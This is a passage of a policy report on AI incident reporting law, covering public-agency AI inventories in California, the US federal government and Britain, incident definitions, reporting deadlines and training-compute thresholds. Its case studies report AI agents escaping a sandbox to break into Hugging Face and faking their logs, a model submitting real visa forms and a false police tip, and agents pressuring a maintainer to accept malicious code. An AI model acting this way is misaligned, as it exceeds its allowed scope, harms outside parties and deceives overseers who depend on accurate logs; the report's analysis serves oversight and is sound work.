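A duty on state agencies to report AI incidents would fall into that gap. The law would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it covered everyone who uses AI. The Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that the rule against commanding states does not apply when Congress evenhandedly regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in. A reporting law for all hospitals, public and private, would therefore be legally safer than one for state governments alone.

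Congress can also make federal grants conditional on reporting. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it ruled that threatening all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercive. A modest cut to police technology grants for states that do not report AI failures would probably be lawful.

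Agencies might still report poor data when they face a penalty. Under a 2014 law, the Justice Department can cut a state's main policing grant by up to 10% if the state fails to report deaths in custody. Senate investigators found in 2022 that the department had missed at least 990 deaths in one year, and that about 70% of the records it received were incomplete. States may not take the penalty seriously if the department doesn't check what they send.

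| | Private firms | Central government bodies | Other public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statistics law | Must comply (45D); small and micro businesses exempt | Must reply, but may refuse with reasons (45B) | Must comply (45C) |
| Penalty under that law | Criminal fine | None; the Board may lay the refusal before the legislature | Criminal fine |
| Main US method | Statutory demand, backed by a fine or court order | White House direction and acts of Congress | For states, grant conditions; a direct federal order to report is legally uncertain |
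| Typical reason for not answering | Relevance, burden, secrecy | National security, research, freedom of information exemptions | Similar exemptions, plus state autonomy in the US |

### How well agencies answer

*California AB 302 (2023)* required an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", meaning software that assists or replaces human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on jobs, health care or criminal justice. In the first round, the state asked 204 agencies and 198 (97%) replied. California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded that none of the 198 reported any such system.

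That was wrong. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use, one in development and one that its agency had abandoned. The prison service has three, including COMPAS, which scores prisoners' needs to guide their rehabilitation. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison service had used COMPAS for at least a decade. Both the prison service and the state's employment department, which uses software to detect fraudulent benefit claims, had replied to the first survey.

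The technology department credits its improved results to closer checking, including meetings with agencies, but it describes meeting only those that had already declared a high-risk system. Six of them withdrew their entries after reassessing them, and four kept theirs. The other 165 agencies that replied had declared nothing, and the department describes no interviews with them. Checks of this kind are poor at finding missing entries, though they are good at removing wrong ones. The increase from zero may owe as much to CalMatters, which had pointed out after the first round that known systems were absent. Political exposure perhaps worked here, but only because reporters already knew enough to see that the first answer of zero was false.

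The federal inventories are much fuller, though hard to compare from year to year. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the 20 had given complete information. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

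Some of that growth reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites a NASA spokeswoman as saying that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started to include research and development projects.

The entries that matter most for safety are the weakest. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, but Brookings found that the entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. Agencies also decide for themselves which uses qualify. The Biden administration's test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed it to whether AI was the "principal basis" for the outcome. Among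 uses that Brookings could match across the two years, agencies dropped 32 from the riskier category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

Several agencies changed their AI inventories around the April 2026 deadline for applying safeguards to high-impact uses or shutting them down, and FedScoop reported that some removed the high-impact label. Some of those changes may reflect honest review, but agencies also have an incentive to reclassify their own systems if doing so frees them from the requirement.

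Other gaps look more like disorganisation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the tax service, counted 126 AI uses in its internal inventory, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Auditors also found tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the inventory. A separate audit of the Small Business Administration, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the agency published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials could not work out why earlier ones had never appeared, and blamed staff turnover and missing paperwork, which a fine would probably have done little to fix.

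Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The government made the standard compulsory for departments in February 2024, through policy rather than legislation. The following month, campaigners asked for a legal duty in Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024). Ministers preferred the policy, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), a letter to a member of the House of Lords, expressed confidence in it.

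Departments were slow to submit records at first. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 in January 2025, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. An official who worked on the rollout told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records. Her team went through the departments in phases, and the total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI* on the OECD's AI policy site.

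The policy does have an indirect sanction. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets funds for a tool covered by the standard. This seems better suited to a public body than a fine, because it comes before the money is spent and affects the team that wants the tool. It does little about tools that departments had already paid for.

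The share of tools that the 125 records cover is unknown. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. That excludes the agencies attached to departments and any tool a department had missed. Murray acknowledged that government has no compulsory central count of AI tools in use.

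Even the official count of Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records can be wrong. Murray told Parliament in November 2025 that there were "over 36" (*Public Sector*, 2025), although the Government Digital Service had counted more than 70 in May. The lower figure probably comes from an official blog post, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which lists 26 central and 10 other records published over "the last few months".

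A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee fuller disclosure. Australia's freedom of information law requires agencies to publish information about how they make decisions. The information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies authorized to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

### Cases that cross the line

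When a private developer works for the military, the work may not appear in either set of records. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The department files no inventory where the public could learn of that use. In Britain, section 45D excuses a company from answering if the answer might prejudice national security. It does not require a minister to certify the risk, so the company seems to make the first judgement.

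The exemption should cover only the secret information, so that a defence contract does not shield everything else the developer does. The EU AI Act comes close to this, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes but still covers a general-purpose model that the developer also sells to the public. Defence customers can demand reports on the secret work by contract. American defence contractors already have to tell the Pentagon about certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, and the Pentagon could add AI failures to that duty. Those reports would help the military but would probably never reach anyone who compiles public figures.

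An agency that fine-tunes a bought model, training it further on the agency's own data, is harder to classify. Under the federal inventory, the agency is responsible and is asked to describe the data used for training, fine-tuning and testing. It can describe its own data but may know little about the developer's. Under EU guidance, whoever modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. An ordinary agency project would not come close to that threshold. It makes sense for the agency to report what it changed and for the developer to remain responsible for the underlying model.

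Whether a publicly funded laboratory can be compelled to provide data depends more on its legal form than on where its money comes from. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a ministry and could refuse a request from the Statistics Board under section 45B. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, also receives government money but is a charity, so it would have to comply or risk prosecution.

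American laboratories can more easily go unreported. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the federal Department of Energy. California's inventory law expressly excludes the university, and the federal inventory excludes most basic research. A large model that such a laboratory trained purely for science might therefore appear in neither inventory.

### When a firm's model fails inside an agency

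CalMatters reports that a fraud detection system at California's employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. The department could know how many payments had stopped and what its staff did with the system's warnings. The supplier is more likely to know how the system scores claims and whether other customers have had the same trouble, so an investigator would need reports from both.

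American rules on medical devices split reporting between hospitals and manufacturers. A hospital must report a death that a device may have caused to both the regulator and the manufacturer within 10 working days. The manufacturer must then file its own report, normally within 30 days of learning of the death. AI reporting could work the same way, with the public agency that uses the system reporting first, because it sees the harm, and the developer following with the technical cause. Both reports would need the same reference number so that statisticians don't count one failure twice.

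Agencies have been unreliable reporters, so the developer's duty to report should begin when it learns of a failure from any source, even if the agency has not filed a report. The developer may be unable to see what happened, particularly if the agency runs the model on its own secure servers. The contract can therefore require the agency to keep logs and share them after a failure, and require the supplier to explain them.

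British public bodies already have some basis for such terms. Murray told Parliament that suppliers must give departments enough information to complete their transparency records. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) advises public bodies to state this requirement when they invite bids, while they still have bargaining power.

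An AI system sometimes affects an agency that is not a customer. If a company's test agent submits false forms to a government website, for example, the staff who receive them may be unable to tell that an AI was responsible, so only the developer can be expected to report the incident.

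## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and by when

Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. Three events from 2026 are good test cases for such definitions. In each, an AI model being tested affected an outside organisation in a way the model's developer had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic eventually disclosed all three, though probably no American AI law required them to.

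### Three test cases

In early summer, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and kept the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that Hugging Face stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

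METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later investigated the breach with OpenAI's agreement. About 700 agents had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The breach injured nobody. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

The visa applications were a much smaller matter. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the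 episode to the government.

Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and that the tip had been marked as spam, so detectives probably never acted on it.

### Four definitions

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set the main legal and policy definitions side by side. Under the EU AI Act, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

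- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California, New York and Illinois define a *critical safety incident* in identical terms. The definition has four limbs:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
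2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

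Only the deception limb can apply before anyone suffers harm. California's act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

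The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an *AI incident* more broadly, as an event or series of events in which AI causes harm, whether directly or indirectly. The cause can lie in how people developed a system, in how they used it or in a malfunction. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legally protected rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), or to property, communities or the environment. This list mostly resembles the EU's, but without the word "serious". The OECD calls events that could plausibly have led to an incident "AI hazards". Its definitions are a benchmark for governments and databases, and impose no duty on companies.

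The fourth definition does not depend on harm. It comes from joint guidance that three American agencies issued in October 2026 for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps protect civilian networks from cyberattack. According to a law firm's summary in National Law Review, a *control incident* happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator set to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an outsider plants hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave, the agencies treat that mainly as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

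The same guidance defines a *control near-miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. A control incident requires no harm, so many control incidents are already near misses in the usual sense, and a control near-miss happens a step earlier. For example, staff might find a flaw that could let an agent leave its sandbox, and fix it before the agent leaves.

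### How each definition treats the three events

The table applies each definition as written, regardless of where the event took place or whether a reporting duty was in force. All entries except California's answer on Hugging Face are interpretations.

| Event | EU serious incident | Critical safety incident | OECD AI incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Possibly, depending on the damage and any personal data taken | No, according to California officials; arguable under the deception limb | Probably, because a company suffered a break-in | Yes |
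| Visa applications | Probably not | No | Doubtful, because the known harm is slight | Probably |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Probably not | No | Doubtful, unless the tip harmed someone it named | Probably, if the task did not call for a real tip |

The visa applications and the police tip fall outside the state definition for much the same reason. Neither injured anyone, and the definition covers deception only of the developer, while any deception here was aimed at a government office. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and if its training took fewer than 10^26 operations, California's reporting duty would not cover it whatever it did.

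Only the federal definition seems to fit all three events, and even that depends on how "significant" and "uninstructed" are interpreted. Whether 20 unprocessed forms are significant is debatable. "Uninstructed" is harder to apply when the operator has misinformed the model. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company's co-founder points out that in some of Anthropic's incidents the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet. Arguably, a model that attacks what it has been told is a simulated target is following instructions and the mistake is the operator's, though the victim suffers the same break-in.

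The columnist also objects to leaving out actions that an adversary directs, because a company often can't tell who was directing an agent that entered its systems. But the distinction is useful for prevention. A developer whose agents obey hidden instructions needs better defences against outsiders, while one whose agents exceed their task unprompted needs to examine its training and sandbox. A reporting law could cover both kinds of action and require the developer to specify the cause once it knows.

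### California's answer on Hugging Face

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

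That is clearly right for the three limbs that require harm. The deception limb is more difficult, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through it element by element, starting with whether the agents used deception against OpenAI. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

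The next element is whether the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the law's wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment but, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

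They think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills raise the potential for disaster, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. They conclude that the breach is arguably not reportable, although the law is unclear.

Arnold and Llerena published in July, and later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. METR's finding that agents faked their own logs, released in late August after Snow had testified, is fairly direct evidence of deception. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk also supports reporting, because it expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both on a small scale, but the scale may not be decisive, because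 the deception provision requires only that an incident demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe. Snow's answer is therefore best treated as one agency's early view of an untested definition.

California had considered a wider definition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of incidents in which, for example, a model autonomously did something no user had requested, or a developer's technical controls critically failed. Both descriptions fit the breach, but SB 1047 also required the incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about scale.

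### OpenAI's notice to the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The notification doesn't prove that the breach was a serious incident, because a cautious company may notify regulators without conceding that it had to. The strongest argument that it was one is probably that a break-in seriously harms property, or that it breaches data protection law if the agents copied personal data.

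Developers have a clearer reason to report a break-in by their AI agents under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI than they do in California. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed it. The code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, so a signatory would find it hard to justify not reporting that its agents had broken into another company.

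### The case for reporting near misses and internal use

Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage, the government will mostly learn of events it would have heard about anyway. They add that under the deception criterion, a developer has to report only if the model was already deceptive and the incident already signals greater danger, but officials need the report to work out whether either is true.

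SB 53's stated purpose supports their criticism. In the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that timely reports would let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The Hugging Face breach was strong evidence of such a capability, so a law with that purpose should have led to a report about it.

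Near misses are also useful in quantity. One false tip to the police may be a fluke, as Hoefer argues, but many such events can show which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the failures. They can also show that some alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm, which developers should welcome.

In July Britain's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. A law that covers only incidents causing harm would not require anyone to report this near miss, which the public knows about because the institute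 chose to publish it.

Voluntary disclosure leaves large gaps. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED warned that the other developers' silence did not mean they had had no failures. By October, Google and Meta had disclosed incidents too, and Google's included a breach from May. Companies that disclose voluntarily also tend to be penalised for it because, as Arnold and Llerena note, they attract more scrutiny than less cooperative rivals.

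One reason to cover internal use is that a developer's own staff often use a model before its release, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers will have. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If developers increasingly use such models to build the next ones, officials who hear only about public products will have an increasingly outdated picture of the best models. GovAI therefore recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses.

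In the American states, the requirement for injury rules out most internal incidents, rather than the fact that the use is internal. SB 53's definition applies inside the company as well as outside. In Europe, the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release is a more direct obstacle to reporting internal incidents, although lawyers disagree about how far it extends.

If a company must report only what its own risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it could reduce its exposure by making fewer or weaker ones. SB 53's quarterly return has this flaw because it covers "any assessment" a developer chooses to make. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for what developers must assess. They would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that companies that look hard for problems don't suffer for finding them.

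### Too many reports, or too little candour

The main objection to a wide trigger is that officials would receive more reports than they could use. In the British test, unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of runs, so a developer that ran 10,000 similar evaluations would have more than 800 events to report. The real rate should be lower, because the institute allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. But developers run many tests, and Sidhu and colleagues note that large volumes of automated alerts already burden the staff who sort real incidents from false alarms.

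Fining companies for failing to report can make the useful reports harder to find. The economist Előd Takáts showed how this happens at banks in a model published in 2011. If the government fines banks heavily for missing a criminal payment but not for reporting an innocent one, they report payments they barely suspect. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

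That mechanism is unlikely to operate strongly under the present state laws, because it relies on heavy fines and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a big developer. The known number of AI incidents is also manageable. TechRadar's columnist counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and put the true figure at probably over 80. A small office could read 80 reports in four months, or 20 a month, although a compulsory system would turn up more.

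A good definition can also limit the number of reports without requiring that someone has been harmed. American nuclear plants must telephone their regulator within one, four or eight hours of listed events, many of which hurt nobody. Aircraft operators must immediately notify accident investigators of an in-flight fire or a flight-control failure, even if the aircraft lands safely. These lists work because staff can tell whether a listed event has happened without judging how dangerous it was.

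An equivalent for AI might be any unauthorised action by an agent on a computer system outside the developer's control. All three 2026 events would qualify, and nobody would have to decide whether the model was deceptive. An attempt that the sandbox blocked would not qualify. California's governor took a different approach in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for a definition covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. Arnold and Llerena would accept loss of control as one ground for reporting, but warn against requiring it in every case because it is so hard to define.

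They also suggest matching the amount of reporting to the incident. Developers could file a short notice for a broad class of incidents, and a full account only for the worst or when officials ask for one. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic report. This answers most of the objection about volume and lets engineers contain a problem before they write about it.

The worry about candour is harder to answer. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and meant for collective learning, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. A rule requiring companies to report near misses could move material from informal exchange to formal notices. Engineers who now tell colleagues at other companies about a close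 call might first have to ask a lawyer whether it was reportable. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what staff knew would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Legal protection for honest reporters can reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it. Companies are least likely to be candid about events that only their own staff can see, because a company that stays quiet about them, or stops looking for them, is unlikely to be caught. Once an agent has reached an outside system, staying quiet is riskier because the victim may detect it, as Hugging Face did. This is a reason to require individual reports of events that reach outsiders, and to collect internal near misses through periodic totals or voluntary reports. The federal guidance makes reporting voluntary even for events that reach outsiders, unless another law already covers them.

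### Recipients and deadlines

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California SB 53, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
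| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most other cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
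| October 2026 federal guidance | NIST and the NSA | Voluntary, after any legally required reports |

The European reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline, presumably because other operators may need a warning. The code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the Hugging Face case better than anything in Article 73.

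None of the deadlines would have let officials interrupt that attack, which was over within hours. Fast reports still help to warn other potential victims and preserve evidence, though slower reports are often more accurate. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, according to the text at Counsel Stack, so a company can meet a short deadline without guessing at the cause.

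From January 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline may matter more than California's, even to California companies. The two states use the same definition, so an incident reportable in one will normally be reportable in the other. A developer that has already reported to New York gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California. Illinois will add two more recipients, its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

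The choice of recipient also affects the response. California's reports go to an emergency office, which should be good at alerting police and hospitals but is less likely to understand how an agent escaped from a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government will often be better placed to act where national security is at stake, and they criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' internal-use assessments. There may soon be a federal channel, since the White House task force has put Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents, according to Hoefer.

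The table does not list the people an AI system has affected. SB 53 does not require developers to notify victims as such, although the police would hear of an imminent danger to life. The federal guidance asks developers to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised or exploited, but only as good practice. In California, victims can report incidents themselves if they realise that an AI was responsible. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal open to the public as well as developers.

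### What changed in 2026

The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year's amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments appear to postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. The reporting duty may therefore be formally in force, but it probably binds nobody until the classification rules apply.

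The delay does not affect Article 55, which the Commission can already enforce against makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 is also the more important duty for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Article 73 covers high-risk systems and a model undergoing a hacking test is not normally one.

California had not changed SB 53's incident rules by early December 2026. The bills the governor signed in September created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* mentions no amendment to the reporting duty, though it is not a complete list. The better evidence is that the governor's panel was still only recommending a 48-hour deadline in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also presents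 wider incident reporting as a proposal. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

### Three clocks

The Philadelphia case shows that a shorter reporting deadline may achieve less than expected when a developer is slow to detect an incident. Anthropic's model submitted the tip on 18 July, and according to TechRadar, the company detected it 72 days later, around 28 September. The police learned of it in early October and complained of a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

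A legal deadline can run from when the event occurs, when the developer detects it, or, if a fuller report must follow a first notice, when the developer gives that notice. Under SB 53, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If the tip had been reportable, Anthropic would have had until about 13 October to report it and would have met the deadline. Under the proposed 48-hour deadline, it would have had until about 30 September. Its early October notice to the police would have been too late to serve as the report, and even with this shorter deadline the police would have waited more than 70 days.

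Counting the deadline from when the incident occurred would not work either, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. Fifteen days from 18 July was 2 August, when nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery rewards poor monitoring, because a developer that never checks what its agents do will discover little and have little to report. The date of discovery can also be ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, well before it traced the July breach to its own evaluation, and a lawyer could defend several dates as the day of discovery. New York's 72 hours may start later still, because the governor's office described them as running from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

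American health privacy law partly solves this problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it, or would have known through reasonable diligence. An AI law with the same rule would have required Anthropic to explain why 72 days was reasonable. It might have had a good explanation, since a single web form submitted during a test is easy to miss among many thousands of actions. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary commercial use. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

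Other developers took just as long. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm its May incident, according to TechRadar. These totals do not show whether a company was slow to detect the incident or slow to report it. A regulator needs separate dates for the incident, its detection and each notification to decide whether to demand better monitoring or faster reporting.

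## Reporting training compute

The frontier AI acts of California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to report an incident, however serious, if all its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute therefore determines which developers must file the other reports. Governments may also want the figure because it gives a rough idea of how fast the industry is growing and which companies can afford the largest models.

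Compute is probably attractive as a threshold mainly because developers can estimate it before training. They have to reserve chips and money for a large model well in advance. They can test the model's abilities only once it exists, and count its users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some duties make little sense if they start that late. For example, a company can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after release that they apply. Compute is also convenient because, as the European Commission (2025) notes, it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number.

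### Estimating from the model

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a "dense" model, every parameter works on every token. The usual estimate for such a model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about four more.

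Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.96 × 10^26 operations, 4% below the threshold in the state acts. The developer then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the successful attempts. If this adds a tenth to the compute, the total becomes 1.056 × 10^26 and the model exceeds the threshold, although it has as many parameters as before.

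When the duties begin depends on what the developer planned. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, describes a frontier developer as someone who has used that much computing power or "intends to use" it. If the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer when training began. If it decided on the extra training a year later, it became one only then. To check the company's account, an official would need its internal plans.

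The formula overstates the compute of sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion parameters for each token, training it on the same 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations. A regulator that knew only the model's advertised size would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

### Estimating from the chips

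The alternative is to start from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. This method works for any type of model and doesn't require the developer to count tokens.

The compute estimate is very sensitive to utilisation, however. The Commission's guidance lists a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If the developer in the example used 60 million hours on these chips at 45% utilisation, the total is 9.6 × 10^25. At 47% it is just over 10^26. This difference of two percentage points is small for an engineer, but it would decide whether the company has to report incidents in California.

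The Commission lets providers use any method, provided that they record their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the EU threshold of 10^25, but it straddles the American threshold, and the California act has no margin of error. A cautious developer near that threshold would comply anyway, while one that wanted to avoid the duties could probably find a defensible estimate below it.

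### What each law counts

New York counts the compute used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning or material modifications by the developer, according to National Law Review. California counts the same things. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is much more detailed, and starts from the rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

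| Computing used for | EU guidance | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data (training data that a model writes) | Counts unless the data are public; discarded samples count too | Not specified |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Counts | Unclear |
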